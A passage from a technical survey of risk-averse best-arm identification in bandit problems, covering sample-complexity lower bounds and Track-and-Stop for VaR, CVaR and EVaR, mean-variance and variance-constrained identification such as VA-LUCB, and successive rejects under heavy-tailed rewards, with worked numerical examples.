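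They also show that, for practical purposes, the unsolvable problems are exactly those with a zero gap, however much of each reward the learner sees. The example at α = 4% is unsolvable if the money tolerance is below 1.1, because B is then the only acceptable answer when C's bad outcome has probability 4%, and C is the only acceptable answer when that probability is slightly lower. A money tolerance above 1.1 makes B acceptable in both cases. Any positive tolerance in probability also makes the example solvable, because C's quantile just above the 4% level is 1.2, which makes C acceptable in both cases.

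## The fewest samples needed to identify the arm with the best tail risk

Elimination methods for quantiles pull all surviving arms equally often, although one arm may need far more pulls than another. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) derives the fewest pulls a learner needs to find the arm with the best VaR or CVaR, and how to divide them among the arms. Its algorithm, a version of Track-and-Stop, attains this minimum as δ goes to 0. For CVaR, the learner must know a bound on how heavy the reward tails are.

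### Ruling out every rival problem

Suppose the arms have distributions P₁, …, P_K and arm 1 is the best. The learner must name arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. It must also name arm 1 with probability at most δ under any other distributions Q₁, …, Q_K that the assumptions allow and for which a different arm is best.

As in the Lai–Robbins argument, only the rewards can distinguish the true problem from a rival, and each pull of arm a supplies KL(P_a, Q_a) of evidence on average. Let N_a be the number of pulls of arm a when the learner stops, at time τ. The proof by Garivier and Kaufmann shows that the total evidence must satisfy

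Σ_a E[N_a]·KL(P_a, Q_a) ≥ (1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. It is 2.65 at δ = 5% and close to log(1/δ) when δ is small.

Let w_a = E[N_a]/E[τ] be the share of the pulls that goes to arm a. The inequality holds for every rival problem, including the one for which Σ_a w_a·KL(P_a, Q_a) is smallest and which is therefore hardest to rule out. The most a learner can do is choose shares that make this smallest sum as large as possible, so

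E[τ] ≥ (1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ)/V, where V = max over w of min over Q of Σ_a w_a·KL(P_a, Q_a).

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) describes V as the value of a game. One player chooses the shares to collect evidence quickly, and the other chooses the rival problem that is hardest to rule out. V is the evidence per pull under the best shares, and 1/V is the characteristic time.

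The hardest rival changes only two arms. It lowers the score of arm 1 and raises the score of some arm j until they meet at a value z, and it leaves the other arms alone because changing them would only add evidence. Let K⁻(P, z) be the smallest divergence from P to a permitted distribution with a score of z or lower, and K⁺(P, z) the smallest divergence to one with a score of z or higher. Then

V = max over w of min over j ≠ 1 and z of [w₁·K⁻(P₁, z) + w_j·K⁺(P_j, z)].

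The constant in the CVaR regret bound involves only K⁺, because a learner with low regret pulls the best arm nearly all the time and never has to certify that it is best. To identify the best arm, a learner must also rule out that its chosen arm is worse than its samples suggest.

If all arms are normal with the same known variance, or come from any other one-parameter exponential family, VaR and CVaR rise with the mean. The arm with the best mean then has the best tail risk, so the ordinary algorithm for finding the best mean finds it.

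### Dividing pulls between two arms

VaR gives the simplest example because K⁻ and K⁺ have formulas. Let F(z) be the probability that an arm's reward is at or below z, and let

d(p, α) = p·log(p/α) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − α)).

To lower an arm's VaR to z, an alternative distribution must raise the probability of rewards at or below z from F(z) to α. The smallest divergence that achieves this is d(F(z), α), which comes from scaling up all the probabilities at or below z by one factor and scaling down the rest by another. To raise the VaR to z, the alternative must lower the probability of rewards below z to α, and the smallest divergence is again d(F(z), α) when the arm's distribution is continuous.

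In the running example at α = 5%, the VaR is 0.142 for arm B and −0.645 for arm A. In a rival problem, the two arms can have the same VaR, at any value between these. The table gives the evidence per pull against each such rival.

| Meeting point z | Pull of A | Pull of B | Average, even split | Average, 35% A and 65% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.645 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| −0.4 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
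| −0.2 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 0.142 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.046 |

The smallest number in each column determines how many pulls are needed, because the learner must rule out every rival. With an even split that number is 0.025, so the learner needs about 40·log(1/δ) pulls. The best split gives 65% of the pulls to B, which raises the smallest number to 0.032 and lowers the requirement to about 31·log(1/δ). At δ = 5% the lower bound is about 82 pulls, compared with 106 for an even split.

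B gets more pulls than A, although A has the larger standard deviation. We infer that B is safe from the absence of very low rewards, and each pull without one adds at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.051, to the evidence. Each low reward from A is direct evidence against A and adds much more.

With more arms, even the best arm may not get the largest share of samples. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example where three arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the ideal shares for finding the arm with the highest mean are about 39%, 42% and 19%.

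### The loss that no sample rules out

For CVaR, the lower bound is infinite unless the assumptions limit the tails. Suppose the learner wants to certify that B has a better CVaR than A at α = 5%. In a rival problem, B is the same except that one pull in a million returns about −52,000. This lowers B's CVaR by 0.000001 × 52,000/0.05 = 1.04, to the level of A's. Each pull of B gives only about a millionth of a unit of evidence against this rival, so the learner needs roughly three million pulls of B without such a loss to rule it out at δ = 5%. Another rival has a loss of 52 million with probability one in a billion, and further rivals can have ever larger and rarer losses. K⁻ is therefore zero, so V is zero, and no algorithm with a guarantee for all distributions can stop after a finite expected number of pulls.

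Agrawal and colleagues restrict the arms to distributions with

E[|X|^p] ≤ M

for known constants p > 1 and M. (They write 1 + ε for p and B for M.) This still allows heavy tails, including infinite variance when p is below 2. A hidden loss of size ℓ with probability r lowers the CVaR by about rℓ/α, so closing a gap of Δ takes rℓ ≈ αΔ. The restriction also requires rℓ^p ≤ M. Together these give

r ≥ (αΔ)^(p/(p − 1))/M^(1/(p − 1)),

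so the loss cannot be arbitrarily rare and the learner can rule it out.

With p = 2 and M = 3, which arms A, B and C all satisfy, B's ordinary rewards account for 0.8 of M. The rarest loss that could close the gap to A is then about 42, with probability 0.12%. Ruling it out takes at least about 820·log(1/δ) pulls of B, 40 times as many as B needs under VaR. Most of these pulls go towards excluding a loss that B, which is normally distributed, would almost never produce.

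An approximate calculation by Agrawal and colleagues gives the same dependence on M and Δ, with a characteristic time of order M^(1/(p − 1))·Σ 1/Δ^(p/(p − 1)). At p = 2 this is the familiar sum of 1/Δ², but at p = 1.5 it becomes a sum of 1/Δ³ multiplied by M². (Their formula has a power of α/4 where their own confidence interval implies the same power of 4/α, so as printed it would make smaller α easier.)

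The learner cannot work out M from the data, since two distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart yet have very different moments. In simulation studies, mathematical analysis of the model can supply a bound. For financial returns, Agrawal and colleagues suggest taking p from historical research, which puts the tail index at 2 to 5 for stocks and at 1 to 2 for daily exchange rates. They then suggest estimating the moment from a sample and multiplying it by a fairly large safety factor, though they accept that this can occasionally fail.

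VaR requires no moment restriction, because moving a millionth of the probability to an enormous loss changes the distribution function by at most a millionth. The learner needs only that no two arms have overlapping sets of α-quantiles. This excludes the example from the previous section in which C's bad outcome has probability exactly α. A weighted sum of the mean and CVaR does require the moment restriction, and the same algorithm works for it.

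### Track-and-Stop for CVaR

The learner does not know the arms' distributions, so it cannot compute the ideal shares in advance. Track-and-Stop estimates them as it goes. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate each arm's distribution by its sample of rewards so far. One extreme reward can push the sample's moment above M, and in that case the learner moves just enough of the most extreme rewards to 0 to satisfy the limit.
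2. Solve the max-min problem for these estimates, which gives the currently ideal shares.
3. Pull the arm whose number of pulls is furthest behind the sum of its ideal shares over all rounds so far. A small minimum share ensures that after t rounds every arm has had roughly √t pulls or more.
4. Compute the evidence that the arm with the highest sample CVaR, arm i, really is the best:

 Z = min over j ≠ i and z of [N_i·K⁻(P̂_i, z) + N_j·K⁺(P̂_j, z)],

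 where P̂ is the unadjusted sample distribution. Stop and name arm i once Z ≥ log((K − 1)/δ) + 5·log(n + 1) + 2, where n is the total number of pulls.

The minimum share in step 3 keeps unlucky early rewards from leading the learner to neglect an arm forever. Garivier and Kaufmann report that these extra pulls rarely matter in practice, but that without them the learner may never stop when the second- and third-best arms are equal.

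Z, a modified log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better the data fit the current ranking than the closest problem in which another arm is best. If the learner is about to name a wrong arm i, the true problem is one in which another arm is best. Z is then at most N_i·K⁻(P̂_i, true CVaR of arm i) + N₁·K⁺(P̂₁, true CVaR of arm 1), so it is enough to show that this sum is rarely large.

The proof rewrites both divergences as the profit from a bet. For K⁺ the formula is

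K⁺(P̂, z) = min over x of max over γ₁, γ₂ ≥ 0 of the average of log[1 − γ₁·(x − (x − X)⁺/α − z) − γ₂·(M − |X|^p)],

where (x − X)⁺ is the shortfall below x and the bracket must be non-negative for every possible reward. Think of the bracket as the factor by which a gambler's money changes after a reward X. If z is the arm's true CVaR and x its true VaR, then x − (x − X)⁺/α has mean z and |X|^p has mean at most M. The gambler's money therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches e^y times the starting amount is at most e^(−y). The learner chooses γ₁ and γ₂ with hindsight, so the proof averages over gamblers with different bets, which costs about log(n + 1) for each multiplier. K⁺ has two multipliers and K⁻ has three, hence the 5 in the threshold. Adding up the error probabilities over the K − 1 wrong arms gives at most δ.

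### How close it comes to the lower bound

The error guarantee holds for every δ. The guarantee on the number of pulls is asymptotic: as δ goes to 0, E[τ]/log(1/δ) is at most 1/V, which matches the lower bound including the constant. The VaR version has the same guarantee, with the threshold

log((K − 1)/δ) + 8·log(1 + log((K − 1)/δ)) + 6·log(1 + log(n/2)).

At ordinary error levels, the additional terms dominate the threshold. The lower bound for finding the arm with the best VaR among A, B and C at δ = 5% is 2,350 pulls, based on evidence of 2.65. Track-and-Stop's threshold is about 30, so it would take about 27,000 pulls, more than the roughly 22,000 that QLUCB needs. Even at δ = 10⁻²⁰, the threshold is twice the evidence in the lower bound.

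Poiani and colleagues prove the first guarantees at a given δ for the original Track-and-Stop algorithm. Their results cover arms ranked by mean, with sub-Gaussian distributions from an exponential family, so they do not apply to CVaR with heavy tails. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) proves a central limit theorem for the stopping time of a related test for a single mean. The theorem requires bounded rewards, and the paper leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

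The method requires considerable computation. Lowering an arm's CVaR is a convex problem, but raising it is not, so the formula for K⁺ involves searching over x and solving a convex problem for each value, much as in the proof for B-CVTS. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the number of rewards so far, so the total time over a run grows with the square of the number of pulls.

Agrawal and colleagues reduce the computation by recomputing the shares and checking the stopping rule only at times that grow by a factor of 1 + η. With η = 10%, a run of 10,000 pulls needs about 100 recalculations instead of 10,000. Total computation becomes almost linear in the number of pulls, and the asymptotic number of pulls rises by at most a factor of 1 + η. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) notes that solving the lower-bound problem repeatedly is especially demanding when nonzero rewards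 are rare.

### Experiments with heavy tails

Agrawal and colleagues tested the CVaR algorithm on three arms with heavy-tailed distributions from extreme value theory, at α = 40%. The arms' CVaRs, in terms of rewards, were 0.14, −0.97 and −1.55. They set p = 1.7 and M = 4.5, which gives a characteristic time of 49.7, and ran the algorithm 1,000 times at each error level.

The experiments replaced the proved threshold with a smaller one, log((1 + log n)/δ). A learner that used the ideal shares from the beginning would reach this smaller threshold after about 240 pulls at δ = 5%. The average stopping times were very close to the values calculated this way, so the learner finds good shares quickly. With the proved threshold, the same calculation gives about 2,200 pulls. The lower bound is only about 80 pulls at δ = 5%, using the paper's slightly weaker factor log(1/(4δ)). The algorithm never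 chose a wrong arm in the experiments, so even the smaller threshold seems conservative, though no proof covers it.

A second test at δ = 5% started with two arms and added copies of the worse one. The number of pulls grew in proportion to the number of arms K, whereas the smaller terms in the proof grow like K⁴.

A third test varied M from 7.5 to 20 on two arms. The number of pulls grew roughly with the square of M at p = 1.5, as the approximate formula predicts, and roughly in proportion to M at p = 2.1. Doubling M as a safety margin therefore requires about four times as many pulls when the tails are very heavy, but about twice as many when the variance is finite.

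To save time, the learner in these experiments updated its shares with one optimisation step per round instead of solving the max-min problem fully. It also searched over x by bisection, which can fail because the function may have several local minima, but in practice this problem never arose after the first few rounds.

### Entropic value-at-risk

Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, extend the method to entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which bounds the tail loss using an exponential moment. Let L = −X be the loss. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

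P(L ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[e^(sL)]·e^(−sℓ).

The right-hand side equals α when ℓ = (1/s)·log(E[e^(sL)]/α), so the loss reaches this level with probability at most α. EVaR is the smallest such level over all s. In terms of rewards, where higher is better,

EVaR = max over s > 0 of −(1/s)·log(E[e^(−sX)]/α).

The EVaR of a reward is never higher than its CVaR at the same α, so EVaR is the more cautious measure. For a normal arm at α = 5%, EVaR is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean and CVaR is 2.06 below. Arm A therefore has an EVaR of −1.45 and arm B has one of −0.18. Arm C has an EVaR of about −4.8, close to its worst payment of −5, while its CVaR is −3.76.

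EVaR also equals the lowest average reward under any distribution Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ log(1/α), where P is the arm's own distribution. CVaR has a similar form, but its constraint is that Q gives each outcome at most 1/α times its probability under P. If s were fixed in advance, the score would be entropic risk plus a constant, and replacing each reward X with e^(−sX) would reduce the task to an ordinary mean problem, but the best s for EVaR depends on the arm's unknown distribution.

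Ahmadipour and Garivier allow any reward distribution on [0, 1]. The lower bound has the same max-min form as for CVaR, but with K⁻ and K⁺ defined by EVaR. Track-and-Stop again matches this bound as δ goes to 0. The stopping threshold is log((K − 1)/δ) + 3·log(n + 1) + 2, because the two divergences involve only three multipliers.

Raising an arm's EVaR to z is a non-convex problem, as it is for CVaR. An arm has an EVaR of at least z if some s > 0 satisfies E[e^(−sX)] ≤ α·e^(−sz). For a fixed s this condition is linear in the distribution, so the problem reduces to a search over one number:

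K⁺(P, z) = min over s > 0 of max over λ ≥ 0 of E[log(1 − λ·(α·e^(−sz) − e^(−sX)))],

where λ must keep the expression inside the logarithm positive. Lowering an arm's EVaR is a convex problem but takes more work, because the condition must hold for every s at once. Ahmadipour and Garivier avoid these infinitely many conditions by using the worst-case definition and optimising over Q as well. The non-convex problem is therefore the easier of the two to compute.

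| | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted rewards | any, if no quantiles tie | E[\|X\|^p] ≤ M | between 0 and 1 |
| Lowering the best arm's score | closed formula | convex, three multipliers | convex, two multipliers |
| Raising another arm's score | closed formula | search over a reward level x | search over an exponent s |

The difference in permitted rewards matters most in applications. The CVaR result covers arms with infinite variance. A heavy-tailed loss, however, has an infinite exponential moment for every s, so the arm's EVaR is minus infinity and two such arms cannot be ranked. EVaR is therefore meaningful only with some limit on the exponential tail, although restricting rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 is stricter than necessary. Ahmadipour and Garivier report no experiments in the main text, so it is not yet clear how many pulls the algorithm needs at ordinary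 error levels.

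## Identification under mean-variance or a risk limit

A learner can score each arm by its VaR, CVaR or mean-variance and look for the arm with the best score. It can also set a limit on risk and look for the arm with the highest mean among those within the limit. The two approaches need different algorithms and can select different arms.

### A price for variance or a limit on it

Under mean-variance, a high enough mean makes up for any variance. At ρ = 1, arm A would overtake B if its mean rose from 1.0 to more than 1.64. A variance limit of 0.5 excludes A whatever its mean, because A's variance is 1.0. It also excludes C, whose variance is 1.48. B is the only arm that meets the limit, so it is the right answer even though it has the lowest mean.

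Vakili and Zhao describe mean-variance as the Lagrangian relaxation of the problem with a limit, with the limit replaced by a penalty proportional to the variance. With only a few arms, the two problems are not equivalent. Suppose a fourth arm, D, has mean 0.85 and variance 0.45. Under the limit of 0.5, D is the best arm because it has a higher mean than B. Under mean-variance, D beats B only if ρ is above 5.8 and beats A only if ρ is below 3.7, so no value of ρ makes D the best arm.

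### Finding the best mean-variance

In 2013, Yu and Nikolova, in *Sample Complexity of Risk-Averse Bandit-Arm Selection*, analysed the simplest method, in which the learner pulls every arm N times and names the arm with the smallest sample mean-variance. If all rewards lie in an interval of length R, the named arm is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ once N is about

max{R⁴, ρ²R²/2} · log(8K/δ)/ε².

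The R⁴ term accounts for the error in the variance and the ρ²R²/2 term for the error in the mean. For three arms with rewards between 0 and 1, ρ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, N is about 620, twice what the mean term alone would require. The constants are slightly too small when δ is tiny. For example, if ρ is large and two arms give rewards of 0 or 1 about equally often, with a gap just above ε, the method errs about 23 times in a million when δ is one in a million. An error bound that Tan and colleagues give for sub-Gaussian rewards leads to the same 1/ε² growth without requiring the rewards to have a limited range.

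Exploration variance does not affect this count, because in identification all pulls are weighted equally and only the final answer matters. MV-LCB incurred a loss in every round on the two arms with constant payments that tie at ρ = 0, but a learner who only has to name an arm can alternate between them without penalty. A tie is harmless if either answer is acceptable, as it is with any tolerance ε above 0, but a learner who must prove that one of the tied arms is strictly better will never finish.

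Mean-variance also suits problems where the chosen arm will be used many times. The variances of independent rewards add up, so the mean-variance of a total over τ pulls is the sum of the τ individual scores. Repeating the best arm is therefore the best sequence fixed in advance, and Yu and Nikolova show that repeating an arm within ε of the best loses at most τε. This does not hold for VaR. In their example, one arm pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 15 otherwise, and the other always pays 14. For α between 10% and 19%, the VaR of a two-pull total is 25 for the first arm twice, 28 for the second arm twice and 29 for one pull of each.

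### Naming every arm worth considering

A learner who has not decided how heavily to penalise variance can look for all the arms that might be best under some penalty. In *Risk-Averse Best Arm Set Identification with Fixed Budget and Fixed Confidence*, Nonaga, Tabata and colleagues (2025) judge each arm by its mean and its mean-variance. One arm dominates another if it has both a higher mean and a lower mean-variance, and the learner must identify the Pareto set, the arms that no other arm dominates.

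At ρ = 1, arm A dominates C, and neither A nor B dominates the other, so the set is A and B. Above ρ = 4.2, A has both the highest mean and the lowest mean-variance, so it is the only arm left. In general, the set contains the best arm for every risk tolerance of ρ or more. Nonaga and colleagues prefer mean-variance to plain variance because it removes steady arms with very low means, but it can also remove the best arm under a variance limit. At ρ = 5, for example, the set leaves out B, the only arm whose variance is below 0.5. At ρ = 0, mean-variance is just the variance, and the set contains a best arm for every variance limit that at least one arm meets.

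Their algorithm, RAMGapE, assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and divides the mean-variance by 3 + ρ, so that one confidence width serves for both numbers. In each round, the learner finds the arm whose place inside or outside the set is most uncertain and the rival that matters most for that decision. It then pulls whichever of the two it has pulled less often. The same rule serves both identification goals. With fixed confidence, the learner stops when the largest remaining uncertainty falls below ε, which takes at most on the order of (K/ε²)·log(K/δ) pulls, apart from a double logarithm in 1/ε. With a fixed budget of T pulls, the probability of misplacing an arm whose gap is at least ε is at most

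4KT · exp(−(T − 2K)ε²/(8K)).

Neither bound improves when the arms are far apart. For ten arms and ε = 0.1, the second falls below 5% only after about 149,000 pulls, so it gives no assurance for the fixed-budget experiments, which use 10,000 pulls.

The fixed-confidence experiments used ten arms with Beta-distributed rewards and ρ = 0.01, which makes mean-variance almost the same as variance. On a problem with few arms in the Pareto set and ε = 0, RAMGapE stopped after 9.7 million pulls, compared with 15.3 million for an elimination rule and 43.5 million for equal sampling. With many arms in the set, RAMGapE needed 28.3 million pulls and the elimination rule 30.0 million, because few arms could be dropped early. A variant that pulls both the uncertain arm and its rival in each round did about as well as RAMGapE on both problems. In the fixed-budget tests with 100 arms, RAMGapE's error fell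 fastest. The averages reported for these tests leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, including the bad runs a risk-averse user would want to know about.

### VA-LUCB: the best mean under a variance limit

Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022) study best-arm identification with a limit on variance in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification*. An arm is feasible if its variance is at most the limit. The learner must name the feasible arm with the highest mean, or report that no arm is feasible, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ. Some algorithms for ordinary best-arm identification also estimate variances, because a mean is easier to estimate when rewards vary less, but they never rule out an arm for having a high variance.

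The algorithm, VA-LUCB, assumes rewards between 0 and 1. After two pulls of each arm, the learner puts the same margin around the sample mean and the sample variance,

√(ln(2Kt⁴/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the arm's number of pulls and t the current time step. Each time step then has three parts.

1. The learner sorts the arms by their variance intervals. An arm is proven feasible if its whole interval is at or below the limit, ruled out if its whole interval is above the limit, and undecided otherwise. The learner never pulls a ruled-out arm again.
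2. It checks whether to stop. If it has ruled out every arm, it reports that none is feasible. Otherwise it takes the proven feasible arm with the highest sample mean, and names it if no other remaining arm has an upper limit on its mean that reaches this arm's lower limit.
3. If it continues, it pulls the remaining arm with the highest sample mean. It also pulls the challenger, the other remaining arm with the highest upper limit on the mean, unless that upper limit is already below the leader's lower limit.

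The learner thus tests means and variances together. A two-stage method, which first finds all the feasible arms and then compares their means, wastes pulls on the variance of arms whose means are clearly too low. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, study the related problem of finding the Pareto set among arms whose means satisfy known linear conditions. Their combined method needed significantly fewer samples than the two-stage one. Their result does not cover a variance limit, which is not linear in the means.

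### What makes a limit hard to check

Hou and colleagues measure difficulty with a sum H that has one term for each arm. Let Δᵢ be the distance from arm i's mean up to the best feasible arm's mean, and gᵢ the distance between arm i's variance and the limit. For the best feasible arm, Δ is the distance from its mean down to the next one.

| Kind of arm | What the learner must establish | Term in H |
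|---|---|---|
| Best feasible arm | its variance is below the limit and its mean is the highest | 1/min{Δ/2, g}² |
| Feasible but worse | its mean is lower | 1/(Δ/2)² |
| Infeasible but better | its variance is above the limit | 1/g² |
| Infeasible and worse | either of the two, whichever is easier | 1/max{Δ/2, g}² |

The best feasible arm has to pass two tests, so the smaller distance determines its term. An arm that is both infeasible and worse can be ruled out by either test, so the larger distance determines its term. An infeasible arm with a high mean can have the largest term, because only its variance can rule it out. If its variance is 0.003 above the limit, its term is about 111,000.

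With probability at least 1 − δ, VA-LUCB stops with the right answer within a constant times H·ln(H/δ) time steps, where the constant is at most 304. For limits between 0 and 1/4, Hou and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the same error guarantee needs on average at least

c · H · ln(1/(2.4δ))

pulls, where c depends on the limit and on the mean of the best feasible arm. The two bounds differ by a factor of order ln H, which matters at ordinary error levels. For H = 560,000 and δ = 5%, the first logarithm is 16.2 and the second is 2.1. Narrower confidence intervals, based on the law of the iterated logarithm, replace ln H with the logarithm of the number of arms and double logarithms of the distances.

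The theorem states the lower bound for every set of arms, but the bound cannot hold for all of them. Suppose the variance limit is 0.1, the best feasible arm has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, and the only other arm has a mean lower by x and variance 0.2. The learner only has to determine that one variance is below the limit and the other above it, which takes the same number of pulls however small x is, yet the first term of H is 4/x². Defining Δ for the best feasible arm by its nearest feasible rival would fix this case. The bound also fails for arms whose rewards hardly vary, because a learner who uses the sample variance can separate two constant rewards x apart in about 1/x pulls instead of 1/x². It is safer to read the bound as applying to the hardest arms with given distances.

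H is infinite if the variance of the best feasible arm equals the limit. With a limit of 1.0, arm A is feasible and has the highest mean, but its variance interval always contains the limit, so VA-LUCB will almost certainly never stop. This is worse than a tie on mean-variance, where a tolerance in the score is enough. Here the learner needs a tolerance in the variance, and Hou and colleagues show how to add one if the learner knows how far above the limit the better infeasible arms are.

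They also tried to adapt Track-and-Stop to find the exact minimum number of pulls. The ideal share of pulls for each arm was hard to compute even for normal arms, because a rival problem can change the variances as well as the means.

### A limit on value-at-risk

David, Szörényi and colleagues (2018), in *PAC Bandits with Risk Constraints*, had earlier set the limit on a quantile. The learner looks for the arm with the highest mean among those whose VaR is at least a given value. According to Hou and colleagues, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the arm it names satisfies the limit and has the best mean, each to within a tolerance.

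In each round, the learner optimistically pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean among those that may still qualify. It stops when that arm's mean is precise enough and its estimated risk is within the tolerance. The confidence intervals depend on the two tolerances, which the learner must therefore choose in advance. To be sure of naming the exact best arm, it would have to set them below distances it doesn't know. Hou and colleagues point out that VA-LUCB also works for a VaR limit, with confidence intervals for the quantile, and needs no such tolerances.

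With a VaR limit of 0 at α = 5%, B and C qualify and A does not, so C is the best arm, though a variance limit of 0.5 excludes it. Confirming that C qualifies requires distinguishing a disaster probability of 4% from one of 5%, which takes about 890·log(1/δ) pulls, as in the search for the best VaR. A tolerance in money would not reduce this number unless it exceeded 5, because C's VaR drops to −5 as soon as the probability reaches 5%.

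### The experiments

Hou and colleagues compared VA-LUCB with David and colleagues' method, which they adapted to variance. They set the adapted method's tolerances to the true distances, which a real learner would not know. Each test problem had a variance limit of 0.2, five feasible arms with means from 0.1 to 0.3, and five infeasible arms with means from 0.4 to 0.6. Across ten problems, the variance of the infeasible arms fell from 0.230 to 0.203, approaching the limit, which raised H from about 9,400 to 560,000. In the last problem, the infeasible arms account for 99% of H.

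VA-LUCB needed the fewest pulls on average in all ten problems, and in the last it needed about 32% fewer than the adapted method. The comparison included a third method that differed from VA-LUCB only in choosing arms uniformly. Each average is over 20 runs. In separate tests with 20 arms, the number of time steps grew in proportion to H·ln(H/δ) and stayed between one and three times that value, far below the proved constant of 304.

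### The three arms under a variance limit of 0.5

For arms A, B and C, the learner does not need to compare means, because B has the lowest mean and is the only feasible arm. The learner has to establish that A and C are above the limit and that B is below it. The table compares each arm's term in H with the number of pulls calculated from the KL divergence for a learner who knows that A and B are normal and knows the two values C can take.

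| Arm | Variance | Term in H | Pulls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.5·log(1/δ) |
| B | 0.16 | 8.7 | 4.4·log(1/δ) |
| C | 1.48 | 1.0 | 56·log(1/δ) |

C is the hardest arm because all its variance comes from the rare reward of −5. In 74 pulls there is a 4.9% chance of never seeing that reward, and until it appears C looks like an arm that always gives 1.2. H makes C look like the easiest arm because its variance is furthest from the limit. H is a fair guide when all arms have the same narrow range of rewards, but these three do not.

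Scoring the arms by mean-variance at ρ = 1 also gives B and takes a similar number of pulls, with at least about 53·log(1/δ) pulls of C. The two approaches differ more in the pulls they require as the limit approaches an arm's variance. With a limit of 0.95, B is still the answer, but ruling out A takes about 1,500·log(1/δ) pulls, while the mean-variance problem at ρ = 1 is unchanged.

VA-LUCB itself would need far more pulls than the table suggests. If the learner knows only that rewards lie between −5 and 5, it has to rescale them to the interval from 0 to 1, which divides every variance by 100. At δ = 5%, its confidence intervals then need more than four million pulls to show which side of the limit each of the three variances is on. Some of the extra pulls are unavoidable when the learner doesn't know the shape of the distributions. For example, B might also lose 5 about once in 100 pulls,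 which would give it a variance of 0.5, and ruling this out takes about 100·log(1/δ) pulls, or 300 at δ = 5%. The rest are needed because the width of the intervals depends on the range of the rewards and not on how much they vary. Hou and colleagues note that VA-LUCB accepts any valid confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow when the observed rewards vary little would avoid many of these pulls.

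## Naming the best arm with a fixed budget

VA-LUCB stops only when its confidence intervals separate the arms. A learner with a fixed budget needs a rule for dividing its pulls among the arms and a way to score each arm from its rewards, but no confidence intervals. The standard rule is successive rejects, which works with any risk measure. Scoring is harder, because a few extreme rewards can ruin an estimate of the tail.

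### Successive rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed successive rejects for the mean in 2010. The learner splits the budget into K − 1 phases. In each phase it pulls every remaining arm equally often, scores each arm on all its rewards so far, and drops the arm with the worst score. By the end of phase k, each remaining arm has had

n_k = (T − K)/(c·(K + 1 − k)) pulls, rounded up, where c = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

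As arms are eliminated, n_k grows in inverse proportion to the number remaining, K + 1 − k, so most pulls go to the arms that are hardest to tell apart.

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, use the same phases with the sample CVaR as the score. For K = 3 and T = 3,000, c is 4/3, so n₁ = 750 and n₂ = 1,124. The learner makes 2,998 of the 3,000 pulls. The table shows a typical run on arms A, B and C at α = 5%, with the standard error of each estimate.

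| Phase | Pulls per arm so far | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Arm dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | −1.06 ± 0.09 | −0.03 ± 0.04 | −3.76 ± 0.89 | C |
| 2 | 1,124 | −1.06 ± 0.07 | −0.03 ± 0.03 | | A |

C's estimate is the noisiest, but C would look better than A only if it returned −5 at most 13 times in 750 pulls, against an expected 30. That happens in fewer than one run in a thousand, and even then the learner would drop A first, then C, and still name B. In the final comparison between A and B, the two are 13 standard errors apart, so the learner almost always names B.

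The phase lengths also determine the error bound. At the end of phase k, at least one of the k worst arms is still in play. The learner can drop the best arm only if it looks worse than that arm, whose gap is at least that of the arm ranked i = K + 1 − k. With light tails, the probability of this falls like exp(−n_k·Δᵢ²), up to a constant in the exponent, and n_k is proportional to T/i. The hardest phase is therefore the one with the largest i/Δᵢ². For light-tailed arms, Prashanth and colleagues prove that the error probability is at most

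4K(K − 1)·exp(−αG·(T − K)/(cH)), where H is the largest value of i/min{Δᵢ/2, Δᵢ²/4}.

They do not compute G, which depends on the distributions, so the bound gives a rate but no numerical value. The learner does not need G to run the algorithm. Tan and colleagues note that not needing such constants is a general advantage of successive rejects over confidence-bound rules, whose intervals contain them.

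### What one extreme loss does

For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues discard rewards beyond a limit that depends on a known bound E[|X|^p] ≤ M, the same condition that Track-and-Stop for CVaR needs. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, study the case where the learner knows neither p nor M. They assume only that the bound holds for some p above 1 and some finite M, and score arms by a weighted sum of mean and CVaR.

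The plain sample CVaR still works in this setting, but its error probability falls slowly. Suppose an arm loses more than x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1, so its CVaR at 5% is −8.9. After 1,000 pulls, the estimate is the average of the 50 worst rewards, and a single loss of about 250 lowers it by 5. This happens in about 1.6% of runs. After 10,000 pulls, it takes a loss of 2,500 to lower the estimate by 5, and the chance of that is about 0.16%. Ten times as many pulls therefore divide the error probability by ten, whereas with light tails the new error probability would be roughly the old one raised to the tenth power.

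In a 2020 follow-up paper, Kagrecha and colleagues prove the general version. The probability that the sample CVaR is off by a given amount falls at least as fast as 1/n^(p − 1). For losses that exceed x with probability proportional to 1/x^a, this probability falls no faster than 1/n^(a − 1). Since p can be any number below a, the two rates nearly match.

### Clipping that loosens with the sample

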